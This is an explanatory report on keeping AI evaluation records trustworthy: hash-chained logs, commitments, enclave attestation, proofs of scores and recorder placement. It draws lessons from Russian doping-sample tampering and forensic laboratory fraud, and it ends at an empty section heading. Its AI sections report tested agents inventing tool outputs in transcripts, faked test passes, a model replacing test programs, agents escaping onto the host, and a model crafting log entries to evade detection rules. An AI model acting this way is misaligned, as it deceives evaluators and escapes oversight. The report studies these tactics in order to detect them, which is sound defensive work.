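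Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest from the start. With each new event, the log-keeper must sign a new top hash that covers everything so far, and the party that submitted the event passes this signed summary to outside auditors. The auditors can demand proof that an event is still in the log, and that a newer version of the log begins with the whole of an older one. A log-keeper who has rewritten or shortened the log cannot supply both. But at least one auditor must be honest, and someone must check every summary, because the log-keeper can safely alter an entry if they know nobody will check it.

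Certificate Transparency uses these methods on the web. Its logs list the certificates that browsers rely on to recognise genuine websites, so a site's owner can spot a certificate issued to an impostor. According to Laurie, Messeri and Stradling in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, proving that one version of a log extends another takes at most 21 hashes for a log of about a million entries. They acknowledge that a dishonest log-keeper could show different versions to different people, and they leave the remedy outside their standard. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors compare the summaries they have received, or that the log-keeper publish them where everyone sees the same ones.

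An evaluator could do the same with almost no effort by sending the top hash of each run's log to the developer and a regulator, and posting it on a public web page. If the evaluator later removed an embarrassing entry before publishing a log, anyone with the hash could show that the log had changed. Full copies are better because they also show what changed, as investigators found with the altered database of Moscow's anti-doping laboratory.

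### Fixing the test before the run

Evaluators can also use hashes to show that they did not change the test after seeing the results. Before the run, the evaluator publishes the hashes of the tasks, the grader and the model file. Afterwards it reveals the contents, or shows them only to an auditor if they have to stay secret, and whoever receives them can check that they match the hashes. Cryptographers call this a commitment. It should be binding, so that the evaluator cannot later reveal different contents, and hiding, so that nobody can learn the contents from the published hashes.

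A plain hash is binding, but it hides only contents that are hard to guess. The expected answer in the slicing task is "ace", one of only 17,576 strings of three lower-case letters. A laptop can hash them all in a fraction of a second and find the match. A yes-or-no verdict is even easier to guess, and anyone can recognise the hash of a model file that is available for download. The evaluator therefore adds a long random value to the contents before hashing them, and reveals it with the contents later. With 32 random bytes, guessing is infeasible even if the secret is a single word.

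Research on agent logs by Dai and colleagues shows why commitments are useful. They wrote rules for detecting altered records, with exemptions for harmless differences. With the exemptions they had chosen beforehand, the rules raised 37 false alarms on a set of 115 unaltered records. Adding exemptions after reading the records reduced this to one, but they may simply have fitted the rules to the data. So they committed the rules by hash before making 84 new runs, and the check for invented text raised no false alarms on those runs.

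A commitment does not prove that the run used the committed files. An evaluator could also commit to ten versions of a grader and reveal only the one that gave the most convenient result. Requiring evaluators to publish a numbered list of their commitments and account for every one would prevent this.

### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an isolated and encrypted area that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or alter. The chip hashes the software loaded there and signs the hashes with a key that should never leave the chip. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets outsiders check which program ran.

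*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies secure enclaves to AI benchmarks. The auditor sends encrypted test code and data to the enclave, and the developer sends the encrypted model, so neither sees the other's secrets. The enclave runs the benchmark and issues an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the data. Customers can later check that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

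The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on three benchmarks with 500 prompts each. Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, which is 2.2 times the $2.61 it cost on an ordinary processor with the same number of cores and about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a graphics chip. (The paper's introduction gives the last ratio as 21.7, but that is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the graphics chip.) The enclave was about 110 times slower than the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with built-in enclaves to bring the extra cost down to about five times.

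Compression also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 58.9% to 51.4%. An attestation can prove that one model is a compressed copy of another, but the certified score is still that of the compressed model.

Researchers have also broken the hardware. SecurityWeek reported on TEE.fail, an attack in which a team from Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted secret keys from the Intel and AMD versions of the technology by placing a device between a computer's processor and its memory. With these keys, an attacker can also get around Nvidia's protection for graphics chips and run AI models with no enclave. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a tested model does not have but the machine's owner does. That owner may be the developer or evaluator whose honesty the attestation is supposed to guarantee.

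Physical access is not always necessary. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The attack runs the attacker's code on the chip's security processor, then reads out the secret behind the chip's attestation key.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers. An attacker would then have to break all of the enclaves to forge a result, but breaking any one of them would be enough to leak the model or the tests.

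### Proofs that a score is correct

A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust a chip. The developer commits to a model and then proves that this model earned the stated score on the stated test. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) calls this verifiable testing. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing anything else about the model.

Producing the proof is slow because it has to cover every step of the model's computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put the usual overhead at a factor of a thousand or more. They cite an earlier system that takes around 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with up to 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving 500 answers one after another would take more than five days, and an agent may call its model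 hundreds of times on a single task. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the work by layer and keeps the proofs for each part under 4 KB, but one part of a fairly small layer still takes about 6.3 seconds to prove.

Anchuri and colleagues reduced the time to milliseconds by checking only a sample. The server commits to all the intermediate values of its computation in a Merkle tree. The checker then picks a random path through the network, from the output back to the input, and recomputes each step on it. The check reliably exposed a server that had substituted a very different model, and it withstood the other kinds of cheating they tried, though they have not proved that it withstands every kind. It also reveals some of the model's internal values.

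An auditor can also save work by rechecking only some of the developer's marks. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) calculate the saving in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*. An auditor working alone has to evaluate on the order of 10,000 answers to detect an error of one percentage point. If the developer marks all 10,000 answers first, the auditor has to recheck only on the order of 100, chosen at random. If the total is off by at least one point, at least one mark in 100 must be wrong, so 100 random checks find a wrong mark at least 63% of the time, and 300 checks at least 95% of the time.

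This saving depends on both sides grading the same way. Human and language-model graders sometimes disagree even when they are honest, and the protocol can detect only errors larger than twice their average disagreement. If they differ by two points on average, the auditor can detect only errors larger than four points.

A valid proof can still support a misleading score. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) took the role of a dishonest developer who sees the audit data in advance. They designed training data around the audit data and then trained the model honestly. This let them prove that the model was over 99% accurate on the audit data, although it scored less than 30% on new data of the same kind. Six of the nine published certification schemes they examined were at least partly open to such attacks.

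Their remedy requires the developer to commit to the model before seeing the test, and the auditor to draw new test data for each audit. Public benchmarks cannot meet these conditions. An evaluator with a large pool of secret tasks could use a public lottery, drawn after the developer has committed, to select the tasks so that neither side could choose them to suit itself. Couteau and colleagues suggest lottery draws as a source of randomness for generating test data.

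### Why a seal cannot make an entry true

Schneier and Kelsey pointed out in 1998 that once an attacker controls a machine, it will log whatever the attacker wants. Crosby and Wallach similarly accept that a malicious client "could insert garbage" and promise only that nobody can hide or change it afterwards, so both designs protect false entries just as they protect true ones.

This is why the harness's own hash chain verified 28 false records in Dai and colleagues' experiment. Some contained invented sentences, and others lacked the model's reply because the researchers had made the harness omit it. This does not contradict the perfect result in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, where the records were forged after they had been written, because Dai and colleagues' harness falsified the records as it wrote them.

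Zhao proves that a stronger seal would not solve the problem of missing entries. Suppose an evaluator claims that an agent never opened the answer file, and the only evidence is a log written by the agent's own harness. The log would be identical, down to every hash, signature and summary held by outsiders, whether the agent left the file alone or opened it without the harness recording it. Any method that reads only the log must give the same verdict in both cases, so it cannot establish that the claim is true.

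In Zhao's model, an incomplete log can still prove a violation, because the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. But the real agents in the Hugging Face incident put false tool outputs into their transcripts, so a recorded entry may also be wrong.

Attestation and cryptographic proofs both show that a particular program processed particular inputs correctly, but neither shows that the inputs were genuine. If a harness processes a faked test result from the sandbox, the evaluator gets a valid certificate for a false score.

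Careful reading does not reliably detect altered records either. Dai and colleagues gave three language models 115 records with one subtle alteration each, mixed with the originals. The model that caught the most alterations flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the genuine ones. Another model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the genuine ones, and panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%.

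### Where the recorder has to sit

Sealing cannot correct a false entry, so the recorder has to receive its information before anyone with a reason to falsify it can do so. The recorder therefore cannot be inside the sandbox, where the tested model can replace the programs whose output the recorder logs. It also cannot rely on the harness alone, since the harness may pass on false output or leave something out.

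A harness has to call the model and act on the sandbox, so Dai and colleagues placed recorders at those two points. One logged every message to and from the model. The other logged every program that started and every file that changed. The harness could not write to this second record, and its only route to the outside was through the recorder. They then compared the outside record with the harness's own. If something appeared only in the outside record, the harness had omitted it. If something appeared only in the harness's record, the harness had invented or changed it.

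The comparison exposed all 28 records that the harness's own seal had verified. In the 84 runs with rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations. Dai and colleagues then gave a model the rules and asked it to invent entries that would escape them. The model succeeded only by repeating genuine sentences from the same record, which worked in all 35 attempts. The researchers changed one line so that each genuine sentence could count only once, and the next 50 attempts failed.

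Both recorders are necessary. In another experiment, a program changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the harness saw it, so the log of messages to the model contained the same false result as the harness's record. The sandbox-side recorder had logged the test program's exit code, which indicates success or failure, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

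A tested model could go further and replace the test program, so that the exit code is false too. The sandbox recorder would therefore have to run on the host machine, beneath the sandbox, and log a hash of each program as it starts. The evaluator could then see from the log that the program reporting success was not the one they had installed.

Dai and colleagues assumed that the operator of the test was honest, because an operator could rewrite the outside record as well. To check this, they retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, all of which matched. This check works when the evaluator and the provider are separate organisations. When a developer tests its own model, both copies belong to the developer, so someone else has to hold the signed summaries or a full copy.

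A recorder outside the sandbox can log when a program starts, changes files and finishes, but not what else it does while running. Dai and colleagues' recorders captured only the exit code of a run's last tool call, because its output never goes back to the model, so they could miss a change to the output's text. An agent that escapes onto the host, as OpenAI's agents did in July, may also reach the recorder there. The recorder should therefore send each entry immediately to a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones. Entries from before the escape would then survive, but the evaluator could not trust anything the host recorded afterward.

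## What anti-doping laboratories learned from tampered samples and data

An anti-doping test depends on a bottle of urine that many people handle, some of whom may want a particular result. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) therefore sets detailed rules on how laboratories track and analyse samples and how long they must keep them. Between 2011 and 2015, Russian officials got around most of these safeguards. Laboratory staff helped to replace athletes' urine at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, and someone later altered the Moscow laboratory's database before WADA could copy it. Investigators discovered the tampering through insiders, stored samples and an earlier copy of the data.

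### One sample from the athlete to the freezer

*CAS 2017/A/5422 Aleksandr Zubkov v. International Olympic Committee (IOC)*, a 2018 ruling by the Court of Arbitration for Sport, describes how urine samples are collected. The athlete shows a passport, urinates into a cup while an official watches, then pours the urine into an A bottle and a B bottle and closes both. The official checks that the caps are tight, the athlete turns the bottles over to test for leaks, and each bottle goes into its own sealed bag. Inside each cap, a spring pushes a metal ring onto teeth in the glass, so that nobody should be able to unscrew the cap unnoticed.

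The bottles carry a code number that a separate form links to the athlete, so the laboratory should not know whose urine it is testing. The form also records the urine's specific gravity, a measure of its concentration, which makes it harder to swap in other urine unnoticed.

WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2025) governs the bottles once they reach the laboratory. The new edition takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, to anti-doping work. It covers every stage from receiving and registering a sample to disposing of it. Staff record each transfer inside the building to maintain the chain of custody.

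Richard McLaren, a law professor, investigated the Russian scheme for WADA. His *The Independent Person 2nd Report* (2016) explains that a laboratory first screens urine from the A bottle. If the result is suspicious, it runs a confirmatory analysis on the A sample. The athlete can then ask for the same analysis of the B sample, which stays sealed until then. The laboratory also compiles a documentation package with the custody records and measurements behind its finding, so that the athlete's experts can check them.

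The B sample is a good safeguard against a mix-up or a mistake with the A bottle, but it gives little protection against a dishonest laboratory, because the same laboratory usually stores both bottles.

Laboratories store samples so that anti-doping bodies can retest them later with better methods or new information. In October 2016, for example, the IOC sanctioned the hammer thrower Tatyana Lysenko over a sample from the 2012 London Olympics.

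### Accreditation and blind checks

A laboratory needs WADA's accreditation to test athletes' samples. Under WADA's standard, it must first pass through three stages (applicant, candidate and probationary laboratory). It needs further accreditation to serve a major event such as the Olympics. WADA regularly assesses accredited laboratories and can remove samples from their stores.

WADA also sends laboratories samples whose contents it already knows. It disguises some of them as athletes' samples, so the laboratory cannot give them special care. WADA can bar a laboratory from running a particular test, or suspend or revoke its whole accreditation, if the laboratory performs badly or fails to keep up with the rules, for example by missing the deadline for a new technical requirement.

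None of this stopped the Moscow laboratory, the only one in Russia accredited by WADA, from hiding positive results. McLaren (2016), in *The Independent Person Report*, calls its method the "Disappearing Positive Methodology". The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2020/O/6689 World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020) describes the steps. When a first screen looked positive, a go-between learned from RUSADA which athlete had given the sample. The deputy sports minister then decided whether to "save" the athlete. If so, the laboratory stopped its analysis, reported a negative result to WADA and falsified its own database to match.

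Disguised check samples would probably not have exposed the Moscow laboratory's falsified results. Such samples test whether a laboratory can detect a drug, which this one could. It falsified results only after someone had identified the athlete and decided to protect them, so a check sample, which came from no protected athlete, would have gone through the normal process.

WADA suspended the laboratory's accreditation in November 2015, almost a year after a German television documentary described systematic doping in Russian athletics. By then, an independent commission had confirmed much of what the documentary described.

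### How staff swapped the samples at Sochi

In May 2016 Grigory Rodchenkov, who had directed the Moscow laboratory and run the one at Sochi, told *The New York Times* that he had helped swap samples during the Games. WADA appointed McLaren that month to investigate.

According to McLaren, the sports ministry drew up a list of protected athletes, who supplied clean urine in the months before the Games. The Moscow laboratory checked that it was clean, and the FSB, Russia's security service, stored it in a building next to the Sochi laboratory. During the Games, the athletes photographed their doping control forms and sent the pictures to an official, who passed on their names and sample numbers, so the numbers no longer hid their identities from the Sochi laboratory.

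The swaps happened at night, after the international staff had gone home. Only one employee had access to the B bottle store, and he carried the chosen bottles out in his coat pocket. He passed A and B bottles through a hole in the wall to a room outside the secure area. The FSB opened the B bottles, and laboratory staff refilled them with clean urine, to which they had already added salt or water so that its specific gravity matched the form. Rodchenkov estimated that they swapped about 100 bottles, between two and 12 a night.

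The restriction on access to the B bottles made the swap easier, because nobody else would notice that bottles were missing. The laboratory also had cameras and an outside observer, Thierry Boghossian, who was there for WADA. He could go anywhere in the building and stayed overnight on 8 and 9 February, but on most days he left by about six in the evening. He told the court that he did not recall checking any camera footage and knew of no other WADA observer who had. Rodchenkov said that no samples needed swapping on the two nights Boghossian stayed.

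### How firm the traces were

McLaren's expert found scratches inside the caps of all 96 B bottles examined from protected athletes at the Olympics. For the Paralympics, McLaren reports marks on all 21 bottles in one passage but on 18 in another, with leaked sediment hiding the inside of the other three caps.

The IOC then asked Christophe Champod, a forensic scientist at the University of Lausanne, for a more systematic study. Champod's team forced open 21 bottles and compared the marks with those left by manufacture and normal use. The IOC mixed the suspect bottles with others from Sochi before the team examined them, so the examiners could not tell which were suspect. A second team then judged the photographs without knowing the first team's conclusions.

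| Marks inside the cap | Bottles (of 232) | What the marks indicate, according to Champod |
|---|---|---|
| Several that are typical of tampering | 36 | Over 1,000 times more likely if someone had forced and resealed the bottle |
| One or more isolated marks | 18 | Nothing either way |
| None | 178 | Over 10 times more likely if the bottle had been closed normally |

All 36 bottles in the top row came from protected athletes. The factor of 1,000 means that someone who had put the chance of tampering at 1% should raise it to at least 91%, not that tampering was 1,000 times more likely than not.

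The factor depends heavily on the experts' judgement of how the marks looked. They had seen no such pattern on 22 normally closed bottles or 24 disguised ones. Even if all 46 bottles are counted together, the true rate of such patterns could be as high as 6%, so the counts alone would support a factor of only about 16.

The Court of Arbitration for Sport had similar doubts. It criticised the small number of bottles, the use of empty bottles in the experiments and the lack of a category for inconclusive marks. It decided that the marks alone did not prove a swap to its "comfortable satisfaction", the standard of proof in these cases. It also noted that a scratched cap does not show what was in the bottle at the time.

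The samples' salt content was the firmest evidence. McLaren's medical expert identified eight samples with salt levels that no healthy body could produce. Six had so much that someone must have added salt, and two had so little that someone must have diluted them. All eight came from protected athletes, and all eight B bottles had marks.

Bobsledder Aleksandr Zubkov's urine sample of 23 February contained 847 millimoles of sodium per litre. Male athletes at the previous Winter Games had averaged 95, and none had exceeded 250. Zubkov's own expert agreed that the level was impossible. But DNA showed that the urine was Zubkov's, so the Court of Arbitration for Sport concluded that he had supplied clean urine in advance, knowing what it was for. According to LawInSport's *CAS delivers two reasoned awards in the matter of 39 Russian athletes*, the court upheld the violation but replaced the IOC's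 lifetime Olympic ban with exclusion from the 2018 Games.

The cross-country skier Alexander Legkov won his appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. His bottles had multiple marks too, but his urine contained neither abnormal salt nor anyone else's DNA (The Sports Integrity Initiative, 2018). FasterSkier quotes the court's view that proof that bottles had been opened would be "considerable, albeit not conclusive" evidence of a swap. The IOC had found 43 athletes guilty, and all but one appealed. According to the court's *CAS decisions in the matter of 39 Russian athletes v the IOC*, 28 of the first 39 succeeded. In 2020 the court ruled on three biathletes whose bottles also had marks. The Sports Integrity Initiative (2020) identifies abnormal salt as the key difference in the case of Olga Zaytseva, who had said she sometimes ate salt by the spoonful.

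A swap leaves no foreign DNA if the replacement urine comes from the same athlete. But two female ice hockey players had joined the protected list late, and Rodchenkov doubted there was enough clean urine for them. Their samples contained male DNA. McLaren called the male DNA and the marks together "incontrovertible evidence of tampering".

The DNA alone was not enough to establish tampering. Vincent Castella, the IOC's expert, found DNA from at least three men in one sample and from one man in another, and considered accidental contamination unlikely. Susan Pope, the athletes' expert, replied that collection cups are sterile but not free of DNA, and that the amounts were within the range she had seen from contamination in forensic laboratories. The evidence of tampering is stronger for the player whose two samples also had impossible salt levels than for the one whose sample had only marks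 and male DNA.

Investigators needed an insider, Rodchenkov, to uncover the scheme, but his testimony was not enough to prove what a particular athlete had done. Without his names, lists and detailed account, they might never have examined the bottles. But he had never seen anyone open one. He admitted writing false bedtimes in his diary, and his entry for 23 February did not mention swapping Zubkov's sample. The court gave his evidence on Zubkov limited weight and relied on the salt in the sample.

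### The samples that WADA seized in Moscow

After the Games, the Moscow laboratory swapped samples about once a month, usually five to 20 at a time. From January 2014, WADA required laboratories to report each athlete's steroid profile, a set of natural hormone levels that stays fairly stable over time. According to McLaren, the Moscow laboratory responded by choosing replacement urine with a matching profile, leaving the values blank, or inventing them. For one leading athlete, it reported a testosterone ratio of 1.3 to WADA, but its own database still contained the true value of 6.7.

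On 9 December 2014, soon after the German documentary, WADA told the laboratory to keep all its samples. It planned an unannounced visit next, but the inspectors needed visas, and on 11 December the ministry warned Rodchenkov that they were coming. He listed 37 samples that he knew were positive and had reported as negative. The FSB's team came the next day to open bottles so that the laboratory could replace the urine. Rodchenkov also had 1,417 older samples destroyed. The rules required laboratories to keep samples for only 90 days, so the laboratory could cite that minimum as its reason for destroying the evidence. When the inspectors arrived on 17 December, they found about 3,000 samples in a store built for at least 8,000.

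WADA took away 3,571 samples over three visits, including 26 from Rodchenkov's list. McLaren's expert found marks on 25 of the 26 caps. Rodchenkov had said he had not swapped the remaining bottle, and the expert examined it without knowing this. This agreement is better evidence than the marks alone because it tested the insider's account and the forensic method against each other. Eight samples had DNA that did not match or came from more than one person, and three athletes' urine had impossibly little salt.

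These comparisons required other samples from the same athletes. For Sochi, McLaren had to search laboratories around the world and found some in Stockholm, Cologne and Lausanne. More than 300 samples he wanted to examine remained in Moscow, where Russia's Investigative Committee refused to release them. Samples stored by several laboratories in different countries were therefore far more useful than those kept by the laboratory under suspicion.

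### The redesigned bottle of 2017

In September 2017 the Swiss manufacturer Berlinger introduced a new bottle, the BEREG-KIT Geneva, for samples like those at Sochi. On 19 January 2018, three weeks before the Winter Olympics in PyeongChang, the anti-doping laboratory in Cologne warned WADA that people might be able to open the bottle by hand after it was frozen. WADA (2018) announced an investigation ten days later. It then confirmed that some properly locked bottles could be opened.

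The Associated Press (2018) quoted WADA's finding that the newer bottles could be opened "without evidence of tampering, whether they have been frozen or not". This is a worse failure than the one at Sochi, where the older bottles kept scratches that investigators could study two years later. A seal that can be opened without a trace can make a swapped sample look more trustworthy than it is.

WADA recommended the 2016 model for PyeongChang. The Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine* reports that journalists from the German broadcaster ARD had opened and resealed both models, so the replacement was safer, but a determined attacker could still get into it. USADA, the American anti-doping agency, had to keep using the new bottles with extra security features until it could get other kits.

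In March a customer reported that some bottles, mostly the Geneva model, had cracked when frozen. The cracks threatened the storage of samples as well as their security. According to WADA, Berlinger announced that it was leaving the business immediately, though it later reversed that decision. Because anti-doping agencies had relied so heavily on one manufacturer, a single design fault affected several of them at once.

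### The two copies of the Moscow database

In October 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the Moscow laboratory's results database, covering samples from January 2012 to August 2015. The copy contained suspicious results from initial screening tests that the laboratory had neither followed up nor reported. WADA wanted the original database and the raw measurements to find out which of these results were real positives.

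WADA needed 15 months to get the Moscow laboratory's data. Russia's Investigative Committee had sealed the laboratory, and RUSADA had no control over the data. In September 2018 WADA readmitted RUSADA, which it had suspended in 2015, on condition that WADA received the authentic data by the end of the year. A team travelled to Moscow in December but could not agree on access. WADA's experts copied more than 23 terabytes of data between 10 and 17 January 2019.

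They then compared the new copy with the whistleblower's. WADA alleged that someone had deleted records and whole tables, replaced databases and removed backups. It also alleged that someone had backdated material, formatted disks, erased files beyond recovery and cut selected commands from the logs of user activity. In November 2019 WADA's compliance committee concluded that the changes were intentional and that some happened while the experts were copying the data.

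The comparison was powerful because whoever altered the original could no longer reach the earlier copy. But a difference between two copies does not by itself show which is genuine, and a whistleblower's copy has no unbroken chain of custody. The traces of backdating and deletion were therefore important because they were in the Moscow data. WADA also obtained 2,262 stored samples in April 2019, so it could check suspicious results by testing the urine itself.

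RUSADA denied that anyone had manipulated the data. According to The Sports Integrity Initiative (2021), the Investigative Committee accused Rodchenkov, who was living abroad, of altering the database remotely. The court sided with WADA in December 2020. Cyclingnews' *CAS slams Russia doping scheme as 'cover up of cover-up'* quotes the court's finding of "deliberate, sophisticated and brazen alterations, amendments and deletions", made to hide what the laboratory had done.

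WADA had to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than the one in Zubkov's case. It also did not have to show that RUSADA was at fault, because RUSADA had to deliver authentic data whoever controlled it. RUSADA (2021) objected that it was being punished over data it had never had access to. Holding it responsible was harsh, but otherwise an organisation could escape responsibility by leaving its records with someone else. The court halved the four-year penalty WADA had asked for, and Russian athletes could still compete as neutrals, with limited use of the national colours. In a notice of 25 January, RUSADA (2021) called the court's assessment flawed and one-sided but said it would not challenge the award.

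The earlier copy could not correct all the tampering, because it began in 2012 and WADA had asked for data from 2011 onwards. It also preserved any results that laboratory staff had falsified before the whistleblower copied them, just as a sealed log preserves false entries made before sealing. The copy still remained useful for years. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2020/A/6834 Svetlana Sleptsova v. International Biathlon Union (IBU)* (2024) describes both copies in a case against one biathlete.

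### Tampering that left no case

These cases don't show how often people tamper with doping samples. Investigators examined the Sochi bottles because Rodchenkov had disclosed the scheme, and they could compare the Moscow databases because someone had passed on a copy. Without a whistleblower, a similar scheme might have left only negative results.

Even in the Sochi samples, where investigators knew what to look for, they found little biological evidence of most swaps. If Rodchenkov's 100 bottles were pairs of A and B bottles, he and his colleagues swapped about 50 samples. McLaren's experts found impossible salt levels or foreign DNA in about ten. At least 18 of the 21 Paralympic samples they examined had marked caps, but none of the 21 had a significant salt anomaly, and the limited DNA tests found nothing unusual.

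In the cases that investigators could prove, the laboratory had often made a mistake, such as adding too much salt or running out of an athlete's own urine. More careful tampering would therefore be underrepresented among proven cases. For the same reason, the absence of a comparable scandal since is weak evidence that the newer bottles and stricter rules have worked.

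## What accreditation and blind testing achieved in forensic laboratories

Forensic laboratories test drugs, blood, DNA and fingerprints for the police and the courts. Many hold accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard that WADA also applies to anti-doping laboratories. Three large misconduct cases give some idea of how much protection accreditation offers. A laboratory in Houston has gone further by hiding test cases among its analysts' ordinary work.

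### What the standard requires

ISO/IEC 17025 covers how a laboratory runs, whatever it tests. The laboratory must look for and deal with threats to its impartiality, such as pressure from a customer or its own managers. It must validate its methods by showing through experiments that they are reliable enough for their intended use. It must label and store test items so that nobody can mix them up, and protect its data from unauthorised changes.

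An accredited laboratory must keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the work. If an analyst corrects a record, the laboratory must keep both versions and note who made the change and when. The Colorado Bureau of Investigation (2024) had a similar rule, which also required its computer system to track every change to a completed case file.

The laboratory checks itself through internal audits and proficiency tests, in which analysts examine samples with known answers. An outside accrediting body then sends assessors, who typically read a selection of case files, interview analysts and watch them work. According to the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Investigation of the Drug Laboratory* (2014), accrediting bodies review a laboratory's management, staff, procedures, equipment, premises and security. International rules for these bodies generally require a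 site visit at least every two years and a full reassessment at least every five.

In 2025 the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American accrediting body, found that all of Colorado's DNA laboratories had exceeded the 18-month limit between yearly internal audits (ANAB, 2025). An assessor can spot a late audit by comparing two dates, but finding a deleted measurement requires going through the raw data of the case it came from.

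### Custody records and the courts

The National Laboratory Certification Program's *Chain of Custody in Federally Regulated Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2024) sets out how American laboratories track employees' urine samples. Each time a sample changes hands, staff record the date, who released it, who received it and why. A locked cupboard or an instrument also counts as a holder. Staff must make each entry when the transfer happens, and may not backdate entries or fill in several at once. The extract below, adapted from one of the programme's examples of common errors, has a gap in the chain of custody.

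| Date | Released by | Received by | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November | Instrument 6 | First analyst | Remove vials |
| 4 November | First analyst | Temporary storage | Storage |
| 5 November | Second analyst | Instrument 9 | Repeat the analysis |

No entry shows the second analyst taking the vials out of storage. They were probably safe there, but the laboratory cannot prove who removed them or when.

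StatPearls, a medical reference work, explains that the defence may ask the court to exclude an item if the prosecution cannot prove who held it at a given time. Courts do not always grant the request. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the US Supreme Court noted that gaps in custody normally affect how much weight evidence deserves, not whether it can be admitted. The court also ruled that prosecutors could not rely on a certificate of drug analysis without testimony from the chemist, whom the defence could then question.

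An examiner copies digital evidence and checks that the copy has the same hash as the original. Since December 2017, Rule 902(14) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence has let a qualified person certify such a match in writing, usually without having to testify. The defendant can still argue that someone else put the files on the computer, because a matching hash proves only that the copy is accurate.

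### The 2009 report and what changed

In 2009 the US National Academy of Sciences published a study of forensic science requested by Congress. The Academy concluded that nuclear DNA analysis was the only method rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person consistently and with a high degree of certainty. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* recounts that, until then, forensic scientists had commonly told courts that their techniques were infallible or had a "zero error rate". The Academy recommended mandatory accreditation, but an accredited laboratory can carefully follow a method whose error rate nobody has measured.

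The Academy's report changed research more than the courts. In 2016 a council of presidential advisers called for studies in which many examiners judge samples with known answers. It found two such studies for fingerprints, only one suitable study for firearms, and too little research to support bite-mark, hair or footwear analysis. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has since begun its own reviews. Ten years after the Academy's report, some courts were still admitting methods it had criticised.

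### Annie Dookhan in Massachusetts

Annie Dookhan was a chemist at the Hinton state drug laboratory for about nine years, until March 2012. That August she admitted skipping required tests and tampering with samples to turn negative results into positive ones. The laboratory was not accredited. A state commission had recommended accreditation in 2004, at an estimated cost of $10,000 to $25,000 a year plus a substantial investment in staff and equipment, but managers never took significant steps towards it.

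Dookhan's colleagues had been suspicious of her for years. In December 2009 she processed 617 samples, 87 of which she listed as not tested. Her supervisors audited her paperwork for that month but not the underlying data, so they missed a sample in which the confirmatory test had twice failed to find cocaine before a third run gave a strong positive. Another chemist secretly checked how much of a testing chemical Dookhan was using and looked at her discarded microscope slides, but stopped after a union official warned against defaming a colleague. Her results alone would not have exposed her, because she reported 3.8% of her samples as negative, which was within the range of 2.2% to 8.5% for the laboratory's other chemists.

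Dookhan was caught through the custody records in June 2011. An evidence officer noticed that the database did not list her as the chemist for samples she had tested, and it emerged that she had taken 90 samples that no one had assigned to her. Managers saw blank lines in the logbook where an evidence officer should have initialled the transfer. By the next day, someone had filled them in with the initials of an officer who had not been at work in the meantime. The managers recognised the forgery because they had already seen the blanks.

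They told nobody outside the building for more than five months. Meanwhile, Dookhan continued to review quality-control records and approved audits that included her own samples. She had already falsified four days of instrument checks that May and signed them off as the reviewer. When anyone tried to edit a locked record, the laboratory's database warned that only a supervisor could continue, but the user could dismiss the warning by pressing "Yes", and the database did not log it.

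By March 2014, defendants had filed well over 1,000 motions for new trials, and about 500 had left custody. In 2017, the state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 drug convictions linked to her work.

### Yvonne Woods in Colorado

Yvonne Woods worked for the Colorado Bureau of Investigation from 1994 to 2023, analysing DNA, the one type of evidence that the Academy had endorsed. *Former CBI Lab Analyst Missy Woods Pleads Guilty* (First Judicial District Attorney's Office, 2026) dates her criminal conduct from 2008 to 2023. *Former Colorado crime analyst gets 10-year prison sentence for manipulating DNA data* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that authorities accused her of altering data to conceal tampering, failing to document tests fully and deleting data that showed she had not looked into problems with the testing process. According to an arrest affidavit, she told investigators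 that she had changed data to finish cases more quickly.

A colleague questioned Woods's work in 2014. The Colorado Sun reported that the bureau took her off criminal cases in 2018 over an accusation of data manipulation but reinstated her after a review. The laboratory was accredited, and ANAB fully reassessed it in April 2023 (Hughes, 2023). Five months later, an intern noticed missing information in one of Woods's 2018 cases, which led to the investigation.

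The bureau first counted 652 affected cases from 2008 to 2023 and was still reviewing Woods's earlier work, according to Tucker and Babineau in *Colorado Bureau of Investigation finds DNA scientist manipulated data*. JURIST's *Former Colorado DNA analyst pleads guilty in evidence-tampering scandal* (2026) reports more than 1,000 cases in doubt. A court has vacated at least one murder conviction, and state officials have said the response could cost more than $11 million. Woods pleaded guilty to four felonies in June 2026 and received a 10-year sentence in September.

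An independent assessment found that the CBI laboratory's earlier leaders had focused narrowly on output, according to Forensic Magazine's *Report Offers Recommendations in Wake of CBI DNA Scandal*. Dookhan's managers had also valued her productivity. In both laboratories, high output should have been a reason to look more closely.

### Randox Testing Services in Britain

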